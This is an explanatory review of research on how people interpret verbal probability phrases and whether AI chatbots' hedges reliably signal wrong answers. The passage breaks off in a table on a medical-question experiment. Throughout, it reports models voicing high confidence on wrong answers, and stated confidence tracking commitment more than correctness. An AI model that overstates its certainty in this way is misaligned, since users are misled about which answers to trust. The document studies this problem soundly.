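Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, had 192 people rate eight sentences about rain on two four-point scales. One measured how objective the statement seemed, and the other measured whether the speaker seemed to be reasoning about the current signs or about how often such signs had led to rain. Replacing "sure" or "certain" with "chance" or "probability" moved the reasoning ratings only 0.13 points toward how often such signs had led to rain. Replacing "I am" with "it is", or "I think there is" with "there is", made the statement seem 0.99 points more objective. Fox and Ülkümen caution that these effects are not directly comparable because the two scales measure different things. Critics have objected that "I think there is an 80% probability" contains two expressions of uncertainty, while "there is an 80% probability"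 contains only one.

The wording can also affect how people use the number. Løhre and Teigen found that people state higher certainty about the same event in the first person. For example, someone might say they are "70% certain" that a runner will win, but that "it is 60% certain". Listeners seem to give less weight to a first-person number. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, report that participants in Løhre and Teigen's 2016 experiments wanted about 69% certainty from a speaker who used "I" before they would advise a patient to take a new treatment, but only 60% from an impersonal statement. Some of the 2016 experiments changed the pronoun and the probability word together, so they can't show which one made the difference.

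Findings are mixed on whether speakers seem more knowledgeable when they use "I" or "it". One of the 2016 experiments found an advantage for "I", and two found no significant difference. A later experiment that changed only the pronoun found an advantage for "it". The speaker's expertise may partly explain the inconsistency. When Juanchich and colleagues also changed only the pronoun, experts seemed more knowledgeable using "I" and laypeople using "it". People may value an expert's personal judgment but want a layperson to rely on outside facts.

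This pattern does not fully hold for managers, who are presumably also experts in their jobs. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) had 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options. Participants preferred leaders who said "it is uncertain" which option was better to those who said "I am uncertain". But they accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone the decision and gather more information.

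Using "I" also makes speakers seem more responsible for what they say. Fox and Irwin suggested in 1998 that this could lead listeners to trust speakers more, but also to blame them more if they are wrong. All these experiments used human speakers, and people may not see a chatbot as either an expert or a layperson.

### When two advisers both say "likely"

People often consult more than one source, and they can combine verbal probabilities differently from numeric ones. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2021) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers both gave a probability of 60%, people tended to settle on 60%, but when both said "likely", people more often concluded that the event was "very likely".

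Most people did not do this, however. In one of the studies, according to Chicago Booth, Gaertig's business school, two financial advisers both called a rise in a stock "rather likely", or 7 on a ten-point scale. About 29% of participants who saw the words answered 8 or higher, compared with roughly 10% of those who saw numbers. The pattern also appeared with real baseball games and when participants bet money on a football game. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations but found no strong support for any of them.

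Going beyond both advisers is sometimes correct. Suppose that an event starts at even odds and two advisers, using separate evidence, each arrive at 70%. Multiplying their odds gives the combined estimate:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{49}{9},\qquad \frac{49}{49+9}\approx 84\%$$

If both advisers used the same evidence, the second forecast adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 70%. Either way, it should not matter whether the advisers use words or numbers.

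Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, gave people two scouts' identical forecasts for a doubles team in an invented tennis tournament. The scouts had either watched one player each or both watched the whole team. The second forecast moved people's estimates toward the nearer end of a nine-point scale by 0.38 points when the scouts had separate evidence and by 0.22 when they had the same evidence, so people did take account of whether the evidence was new. The shift was also larger when the forecasts were given in words (0.45 points) than in numbers (0.15 points).

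The effect of format was less robust in some cases. For forecasts on the "likely" side, which include the best-known example, the difference between words and numbers was not statistically significant (0.45 against 0.28). In a second experiment, where the scouts' forecasts differed slightly, words still produced larger shifts on average but did not significantly increase the share of people who moved toward the extreme.

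Teigen and colleagues argue that direction, not a high or low probability, causes the shift. Mislavsky and Gaertig could not separate the two, because "likely" is both high and positive and "unlikely" is both low and negative. They did try telling participants that a forecast above 50% was a good sign, but Teigen and colleagues object that this changes valence, not direction. In their own stock experiment, they added a low positive phrase and a higher negative one. Participants rated the chance of a rise from 1 to 10 after one analyst's forecast, and again after a second analyst had said the same thing:

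| Both analysts' forecast | Average meaning in isolation | Rating after one | Rating after both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 68% | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| "A chance" | 42% | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| 60–70% | – | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | – | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |

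Repeating "a chance" raised expectations even though the phrase meant less than 50%, and repeating "not completely certain" lowered them. This is good evidence that probability phrases convey direction. But repeated numbers also raised the ratings in the last two rows, which does not fit the claim that two forecasts of 60% combine to 60%. The rating scale may be the reason. Mislavsky and Gaertig labeled every step, so someone who had read "60% to 69%" could choose the step with that label, while Teigen and colleagues labeled only the two ends.

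When the analysts disagreed, the order of the forecasts mattered much more than direction. People who read 30–40% and then 60–70% ended at 6.1, while those who read them in the opposite order ended at 4.7. In another experiment, Teigen and colleagues avoided this problem by having some people judge single forecasts and others judge pairs. Pairs of positive phrases raised estimates by 4 percentage points compared with the average of the two single forecasts, pairs of negative phrases lowered them by 6, and pairs of numbers raised them by 2.

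When a chatbot answers the same question twice, it draws on the same information both times. A second "likely" should therefore hardly raise the user's confidence, but some users will probably conclude "very likely", even if the answer is wrong both times. Words can also hide disagreement. People thought two analysts broadly agreed when one said "a chance" and the other said "rather likely", but not when one said 30–40% and the other said 60–70%.

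## How does context change what a phrase means?

The same reader can take the same phrase to mean quite different probabilities in different sentences, partly because of the base rate, which is how common an event is in general. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986), professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical events. Their average reading of "chance" was 18% for one rare event, which *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) identifies as life-threatening effects of a flu shot. For a very common event, a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, the average was 39%.

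Sprained ankles and deadly vaccine reactions differ in more than how common they are, so in the second experiment students read forecasts with similar content that differed only in how probable a separate group had judged the events beforehand. In Wallsten and Budescu's example, people take "probable" snow in the mountains of North Carolina to mean a higher probability in December than in October. The base rate strongly affected how students read neutral terms such as "possible" and high ones such as "usually", but had much less effect on low ones such as "rarely". Readers seemed to average the phrase's meaning and the base rate in some way.

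With a hedged answer, the user's counterpart to a base rate is how plausible the answer seemed already. Suppose that a model puts "probably" before two answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, and that the user takes "probably" to mean 70% but averages it equally with the answer's plausibility. If the first answer had seemed 90% plausible and the second 30%, the user ends up at

$$\frac{70\%+90\%}{2}=80\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{70\%+30\%}{2}=50\%$$

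Suppose a model attaches "probably" to two answers that are equally likely to be wrong, one plausible and one surprising. A user who averages the hedge with their own sense of plausibility, and checks anything below 60%, would check only the surprising answer. Users are least likely to catch plausible mistakes unaided, so the hedge would fail where they most need it. Averaging is reasonable when the user has knowledge the model lacks, as a pharmacist who finds a "probably" implausible may. It does harm when the user's sense of plausibility adds nothing to what the model's estimate already reflects.

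The review also describes experiments by Tsao and Wallsten in which the meaning of phrases, particularly those for low and medium probabilities, depended on whether there were two possible outcomes or four. Windschitl and Weber, in *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?*, found that people's sense of certainty could also depend on how typical an event seemed of its setting, regardless of how common they thought it was. Context affected how certain people felt even when an expert had given them a number.

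### Severe outcomes and tactful doctors

Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), found that people on average read "likely" as a higher probability when an illness was serious than when it was mild. If only base rates mattered, they would read it as a lower one, because serious illnesses are usually rarer. Weber and Hilton attributed the differences between medical events to both perceived severity and perceived base rate, and found strong further effects of context that neither explained. They suggested that severe events draw attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect".

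Because severe medical outcomes tend to be rare, Wallsten and Budescu consider the separate effects of severity and rarity hard to disentangle. They cite a 1991 study by Sutherland and colleagues in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of two side effects of a blood transfusion, illness and death. This similarity doesn't rule out a severity effect, because death is presumably the rarer outcome, and severity could have raised the probability patients inferred while rarity lowered it by the same amount.

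A cleaner test compares outcomes that differ in severity but are equally common. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* lists a 2011 study by Harris and Corner among those that found higher readings for more severe outcomes once researchers had controlled for base rates. Bonnefon and Villejoubert did this by choosing two conditions, deafness and insomnia, that each had an incidence of about 4% in France. (Their participants may not have known that the two were equally common.)

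In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert also proposed an explanation other than worry, which is that people often use probability phrases to soften unwelcome remarks. Someone who tells a friend "you might be misinformed" may have no doubt about it. In a sample of American English that they cite, speakers used 39% of their probability expressions to be tactful in this way. If listeners know this, then the worse a doctor's news is, the more of them will think the doctor is fairly sure and is saying "possibly" to be kind.

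In the experiment, 810 French adults imagined that their family doctor had said they would "possibly" suffer from each condition soon. They rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. The researchers took each person's highest-rated probability as that person's interpretation of "possibly". Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to announce the news tactfully.

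| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Average reading among those who heard tact | 71% | 74% |
| Average reading among those who heard uncertainty | 57% | 55% |
| Average reading overall | 59% | 67% |

The overall difference of 8 points is small compared with the spread between people (0.23 standard deviations) and comes mostly from the first row. If 60% of participants had also heard tact in the news about insomnia, and the readings in each group had stayed the same, the average for insomnia would have been 0.6 × 71% + 0.4 × 57% ≈ 65%. Severity made almost no difference among the 295 people who heard uncertainty in both cases, with readings of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

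This fits the politeness explanation well but does not prove it. Participants explained the doctor's word choice only after giving their ratings, so some who had already picked a high probability may have cited tact to justify it. The researchers also excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news. Other evidence supports the explanation, however. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes further studies in which listeners who assumed that a speaker was polite or cautious adjusted the numbers they attached to phrases. It also notes that almost all earlier research looked at listeners, so it is unclear how often speakers intend the tact that listeners hear. The studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews suggest that speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious and when they address someone of higher status.

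Tact and doubt call for opposite responses from a chatbot's user. If a model says "it's possible that this mole is cancerous" because it is uncertain, a user who mistakes the phrase for tact will overestimate the chance of cancer and miss the warning that the model may be wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* suggests that people may intuitively attribute human motives to language models, but the experiments on tact used human speakers. Some users may instead think the model is hedging to avoid liability, as the participants mentioned earlier did.

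People can also read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes a good outcome. Wallsten and Budescu describe a study by Mullet and Rivet of 24 French expressions used in predictions about schoolchildren. People gave the expressions higher probabilities when the prediction was that a child would pass a test than when it was that the child would fail. This could be another base-rate effect if people expect most children to pass, but a study with lotteries found a similar pattern.

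These French results, and Teigen's work on Norwegian phrases and the number of alternatives, indicate that context also changes what phrases mean in languages other than English. But each study used only one language, so they cannot show whether the effects are larger in some languages or cultures than in others.

### The phrases a speaker could have chosen

A listener can also learn something from the phrases a speaker did not use. "Likely" suggests a less clear case than most if the speaker often says "almost certain", and a clearer one if the speaker usually says "I have no idea".

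Evidence is mixed on whether the available alternatives change a phrase's meaning. Fillenbaum and colleagues (1991), whose work Wallsten and Budescu review, measured which probabilities people thought a core phrase such as "likely" could describe. Adding "very likely" or "almost certain" to the list didn't change those judgments, but it made people less inclined to choose the core phrase as the best description of some events. The order of the list had a clearer effect. Hamm found that people agreed more about the meanings of 19 phrases, and distinguished them better, when the phrases appeared in order of strength than when they appeared in random order. Chatbot users normally see phrases one at a time and in no particular order, which is closer to Hamm's random-order condition.

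A phrase's meaning also depends on who chose it. In two studies, people who received a verbal forecast generally took it to mean a probability closer to 50% than its writer had intended. In one of the studies, people also interpreted a phrase as covering a wider range of probabilities when someone else had chosen it. A model's "almost certainly" may therefore sound less sure to users than to the developer who wrote its instructions.

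Schuster and Degen found in 2019 that listeners quickly adjust the probabilities they attach to a particular speaker's phrases. This raises the question of whether a chatbot's earlier answers change how users respond to its later ones.

### How the same AI phrases fared in different settings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent or say they would look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and choosing to look it up scored zero. The points did not affect their pay. The researchers took phrases that nine publicly available language models commonly produced and sorted them into high confidence ("undoubtedly it's"),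 moderate confidence ("I believe it's") and low confidence ("it could be").

The answers were hidden, so players had to respond to the phrase rather than use their own knowledge. They also couldn't reject an answer for being wrong, so the experiments measured willingness to rely on an answer, not error detection.

Each of the three experiments recruited 50 people in the United States. In the experiment on earlier interactions, everyone played with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderate phrases for 20 questions. For the other ten, one used high-confidence phrases and the other used low-confidence ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time with the confident agent and 57% with the unconfident one. (The paper's running text gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) The gap was largest for "I'm pretty sure it's", at 20%, but picking the largest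 of many differences tends to exaggerate it.

A contrast effect plausibly explains why players relied more on the unconfident agent. "I think it's" sounds doubtful after "undoubtedly" and fairly sure after "it could be". Players' opinion of the agent does not explain it, since they rated its competence at 2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the confident agent, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74%.

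The 5-point gap is less certain than the paper implies. The paper's significance test appears to treat 1,000 random resamples of each agent's data as separate observations, even though resampling adds no new data. The gap is based on about 1,000 real judgments per agent. If those judgments were independent, the gap's standard error would be a little over 2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

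The agent's manner made less difference on average. When it opened half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", people rated it as much warmer and somewhat more competent, but relied on it only 1.7% more. The published version by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025), which covers nine studies and 450 participants, reports that polite openings made people rely on the agent 30% more. In the preprint, a figure of 30% is instead the difference in reliance between groups of users who differed in how competent they found the greeting agent. This is a correlation, and people who were already inclined to rely on the agent may have rated it as more competent.

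In the third experiment, five agents answered questions from different academic subjects, using the same three levels of confidence. Players relied on them at these rates:

| Phrase | College mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 90% | 87% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Moderate confidence | 59% | 60% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Low confidence | 15% | 12% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

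Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation and carry that belief over to language models. The belief would work much like a base rate, because users would combine the phrase with their prior opinion of how often a machine gets such questions right.

A single dictionary of phrases cannot make users interpret a phrase the same way in medical, legal and trivia questions. A definition of "possibly" that suits a geography quiz does not account for a patient who takes the word as tact, and a phrase that persuades people in mathematics persuades fewer in law. Developers would have to test their phrases separately in each subject, using the mix of phrases the model produces.

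The harm depends on how large the shifts are. In the table above, changing the subject moves reliance by at most 10 points, while moving up or down one confidence level changes it by at least 27. The three levels keep the same order in every subject, so users could still tell a model's confident answers from its doubtful ones. Base rates can do more harm. The weather forecasters' two readings of "chance" were 21 points apart, not much less than the 29 points between the average lay readings of "possible" and "likely" in health studies. With shifts that large, users could read a weaker phrase about a common event as equally strong as a stronger phrase about a rare one, and they would no longer rank the answers by the model's confidence.

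## Do language models hedge when they are wrong?

Language models hedge somewhat more often when they are wrong than when they are right, but they don't hedge most of their wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (which anyone can download), including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question came in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail missing. Without being asked to mention their uncertainty, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

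About 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. Hedges appeared on 11 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones. A user who checked only the 17 hedged answers would catch 11 errors, while checking 17 answers at random would catch 7 or 8. The hedges are therefore targeted, meaning that hedged answers are more likely than the others to be wrong. But the targeting is weak (an AUC of 0.56), and a user who checked only hedged answers would miss three in four errors.

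Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. Hedges may be more common in everyday use, because the researchers told the models to answer concisely. They also counted answers containing "likely" as unhedged.

The problem is clearest with incomplete questions, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no mention of Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions, but they hedged wrong answers about as often in both cases (27% and 22%, a difference that could be chance). Only 6% of the guesses mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. These answers should have been among the easiest to hedge, because the missing name can be detected from the question alone, without any insight into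 the model's own knowledge.

### Three places to look for a model's doubt

Researchers look for a model's uncertainty in its token probabilities, in the confidence it states when asked, and in the hedges it writes unprompted.

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where researchers compare the probabilities of the option letters. If "B" has a probability of 45% and all four letters together have 90%, the model's confidence in B is 45/90, or 50%.

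A model's confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the probability of a sentence also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase the same answer. Researchers therefore often ask the model the same question many times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If 5 out of 20 do, they put the model's confidence at 75%.

Researchers get a model's stated confidence by asking it for a percentage or a label from a scale. They can do this even when a company keeps the model's token probabilities private. However, the model generates the number as text, and it may have learned which numbers usually appear in statements of confidence rather than how to assess its answer.

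To measure unprompted hedging, researchers collect ordinary answers and have raters or a program look for phrases such as "I think". Hedges are the crudest of the three signals, but the only one a typical user sees.

### Information that never reaches the text

The three signals can differ greatly for the same answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57% of them right but stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of its answers.

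| Signal | AUC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model stated | 0.55 |
| Spread of its token probabilities at the start of the answer | 0.70 |
| Probes of its internal activations | 0.62 to 0.84 |

A probe is a simple statistical classifier that learns to predict, from the numbers inside a model, whether the model's answer is right. Cacioli trained the probes with an answer key, so they show that the model contains information about its errors, but not that it can use that information.

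This information can get lost because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose it gives "1961" a probability of 55% and "1962" a probability of 45%. If it writes "1961", the sentence looks the same as if the probability had been 99%. To write "I think it was 1961" instead, the model must have learned to base its hedges on its internal state, which it doesn't need to do to answer the question. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar which found that a model's activations encode the accuracy of its answers and its stated confidence along unrelated directions. The model can therefore change its stated confidence without changing the signal that tracks accuracy.

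### Few hedges, and a way to score them

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models hedge, earlier than their trivia game with hidden answers. They gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such expressions, 65% did, and most models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or for expressions of certainty, 20% of answers had wording such as "I'm certain" and 14% expressed doubt.

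Answers with expressions of certainty were wrong 47% of the time on average, and those with expressions of doubt were wrong 68% of the time. (Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.) The wording therefore carried some information, but "I'm certain" overstates the reliability of an answer with a 53% chance of being right. Better models would get more of these questions right, which would lower the 47% even if their wording were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Answers that express neither certainty nor doubt are also a problem, since participants in a related experiment relied on them about as much as on confident ones.

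Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a measure called faithfulness, which compares a model's wording with its own confidence instead of with the truth. For a response that makes n claims,

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i)-\text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Here dec(A) is the probability a reader would assign to claim A from its wording alone, and conf(A) is the share of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict it. Suppose 11 of the 20 are consistent with "1961", so the model's confidence is 0.55. An unhedged "1961" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.55. If readers take "I think it was 1961" to mean a 70% probability, that answer has a faithfulness of 0.85.

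To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged these scores, giving every level of confidence equal weight. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5 on this average. Five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 under an ordinary prompt because they wrote no hedges. When models were told to hedge if uncertain, the best score was 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on questions about people and things that are often obscure.

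Even 0.70 is lower than the 0.75 a model would score by labeling every answer "fifty-fifty", since a confidence level chosen evenly between 0 and 1 is on average 0.25 away from 0.5. Those identical hedges would not help users tell which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues also directly measured the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, and found only a weak one in two of their best-scoring cases.

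Faithful hedging is also limited as a way to detect errors, because it can warn users only when the model's answers vary across repeated attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, a decisive statement of that answer is perfectly faithful.

### Stated confidence as a sign of commitment

Asking a model for its confidence does not solve the problem, because the number it gives may measure something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, the models were given their answers again and chose either to show them to an imaginary user or to replace them with "I don't know". Kumaran did not tell the models about this choice before they gave their ratings.

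Kumaran then calculated how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones and how well it separated the answers a model kept from those it withdrew. Four models took part without step-by-step reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), each on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Signal | AUC for right against wrong answers | Median advantage in predicting the model's decision |
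|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Confidence on a labeled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Confidence as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 |

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The result for stated confidence also held for four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Think.

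Part of this could happen even if the ratings were only noisy estimates of accuracy. For example, if a model withdrew every answer it had rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions, but it was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it would do little to help a user find errors.

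Models' decisions to withdraw or keep an answer were slightly informative about whether it was right. In every test, models withdrew a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

### Does a hedge mean the same thing from one subject to the next?

A model could use hedging words differently from people and still be useful if it used them consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was about 80%, users could learn that. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models are consistent in this way. They asked 13 models to answer questions from 11 datasets and to hedge when uncertain, and they estimated the models' confidence by repeated sampling. For each phrase, they averaged a model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked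 how well this average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

On new questions from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other datasets they were off by 12 to 29 points. The error for GPT-5 rose from 11 points to 26. A user who had learned how often GPT-5's "probably" answers are correct in one subject could easily be misled in another.

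For many models, the order of the hedges varies across datasets, although the difference between a hedge and no hedge is fairly stable. Rankings of the phrases from different datasets had an average correlation of at least 0.68 for most models, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

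Newer models did not clearly do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were small, at 8 points within a dataset and 12 across datasets, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. That level is easy to predict, and users learn little from the model's choice of phrase.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* covers six more languages and uses native speakers' readings of hedges to convert them into probabilities. It tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and stated percentages. Some stated percentages were below the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options. On open questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots, neither hedges nor average token probabilities were reliable estimates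 of the chance that an answer was correct, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively.

Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. Among readers, Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to weak phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to strong phrases. But each language had only 7 to 10 raters. Each group also read phrases in its own language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

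### Do models mean by "likely" what people mean?

When models only have to read a phrase such as "likely", they interpret it much as people do. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, 2024) asked 94 people and ten models to read sentences and judge how probable the person described thought something was. In one sentence, for example, Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

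The models had more trouble when they had information about whether the statement was true. For the same phrase, the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the question was still about the speaker's belief. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller bias.

Other methods give less reassuring results. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, offered models a choice between two lotteries with a $100 prize. One gave a stated chance of winning, such as 45%, and the other described winning as, for instance, "likely". The stated chance at which a model chose each lottery half the time is the value it seemed to place on the phrase. The human figures come from the study by Belem and colleagues:

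| Phrase | People | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Very likely | 90% | 68% | 52% | 83% |
| Likely | 80% | 50% | 46% | 65% |
| Possible | 60% | 4% | 4% | 55% |

GPT-5-Mini treated "likely" as a 50% chance, while people read it as 80%. But the people translated phrases into numbers, whereas the models had to choose between gambles with vague odds and gambles with stated odds. A model that avoids vague odds, as people often do, would choose the stated odds even if it also read "likely" as 80%. The values of 4% for "possible" look more like a habit of taking the stated odds than an interpretation of the word. Wang and colleagues may therefore have measured the models' avoidance of vague odds as well as their interpretation of the phrases.

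Users most need to know how often a model is right when it chooses a phrase itself. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted whether the model's answers were correct. On science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" got a value of 0.36, compared with 0.85 in a table of human interpretations.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. GPT-4o's published values range from exactly 0 (for "likely") to exactly 1, and the rest are all multiples of 1/31. One would expect this pattern if the original values spanned only 0.31 and were then stretched to run from 0 to 1. If so, 0.36 does not mean that "very likely" answers were right 36% of the time.

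Stretching would not change the order of the phrases, though, and GPT-4o's order differs from people's. Its "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than its "almost certain", which was better than its "very likely". People rank "I think" last of the three. A mismatch like this can make hedges misleading. When Duan and colleagues used people's readings of the phrases to score GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.41, below chance, so a reader who trusted the stronger phrases would have done slightly worse than one who guessed. In the other seven combinations of model and dataset, people's readings did better than chance.

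A good score on a test of interpretation is therefore no evidence that a model's own hedges are reliable.

### Can preference training explain the missing hedges?

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it on examples to follow instructions. They then train it on people's preferences, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the unhedged answer, hedging lowers the chatbot's scores and it learns to leave hedges out.

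Zhou and colleagues found evidence that preference training discourages language models from hedging. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the instruction-tuned model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the model with preference training expressed certainty more often than doubt. A public reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to the openings of plain answers, 0.82 to confident openings such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 to hedged openings. In four datasets used to train this reward model, hedges were also less common in the preferred texts (4.47%) than in the rejected ones (5.02%).

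The bias in the datasets is small and may have another cause. People hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected hedged texts because they contained worse answers. One of the four datasets is also synthetic. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence, because the openings contained no answers that could be right or wrong. These scores suggest that a small bias in the data can become a large penalty by the time it reaches the chatbot.

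Later work supports this part of the explanation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how reward models score answers with and without expressions of uncertainty. Every model tested scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged ones, even though a hedge at least warns the reader. The models' accuracy at picking out the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge.

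But models without preference training do not hedge when they should either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models of this kind in English, Japanese and Classical Chinese. None expressed significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The Classical Chinese model expressed uncertainty more often on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019, continued a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". Preference training can't explain why these models fail to hedge on unfamiliar questions, though they are tiny by current standards and the sets of questions were small, so a large base model might do better.

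The text that models learn from also affects their hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counted expressions of certainty and doubt in training data and found that their frequency varied by domain. A model may therefore hedge in a medical answer because medical writers do, whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong.

Later training does not always make verbalized uncertainty worse. In the study of seven languages, instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than base models when they expressed their confidence in words or percentages, but their token probabilities were less well calibrated. The instruction-tuned models that developers release have often had preference training too, so the study can't separate the effects of the two stages.

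Preference training is thus a good explanation for why chatbots hedge so rarely, but it doesn't explain well why their hedges so often miss the wrong answers. Removing the bias against hedging from preference data would probably make chatbots hedge more, but there is little reason to expect their hedges to be more likely to fall on wrong answers.

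## What happens when hedges are placed without regard to whether the answer is right?

Hedges that appear equally often on right and wrong answers give users no information about which answers to doubt, but they can still change what users do. When Kim and colleagues hedged a system's answers at random, users' accuracy went up.

In September 2023, researchers had 404 people answer the same eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of these answers were right and four were wrong, which means the 50% error rate does not measure Copilot's accuracy.

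One group saw AI answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The answers with hedges were chosen at random, so the hedges had an expected AUC of 0.5 as a signal of error.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half | No AI |
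|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answer based on own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

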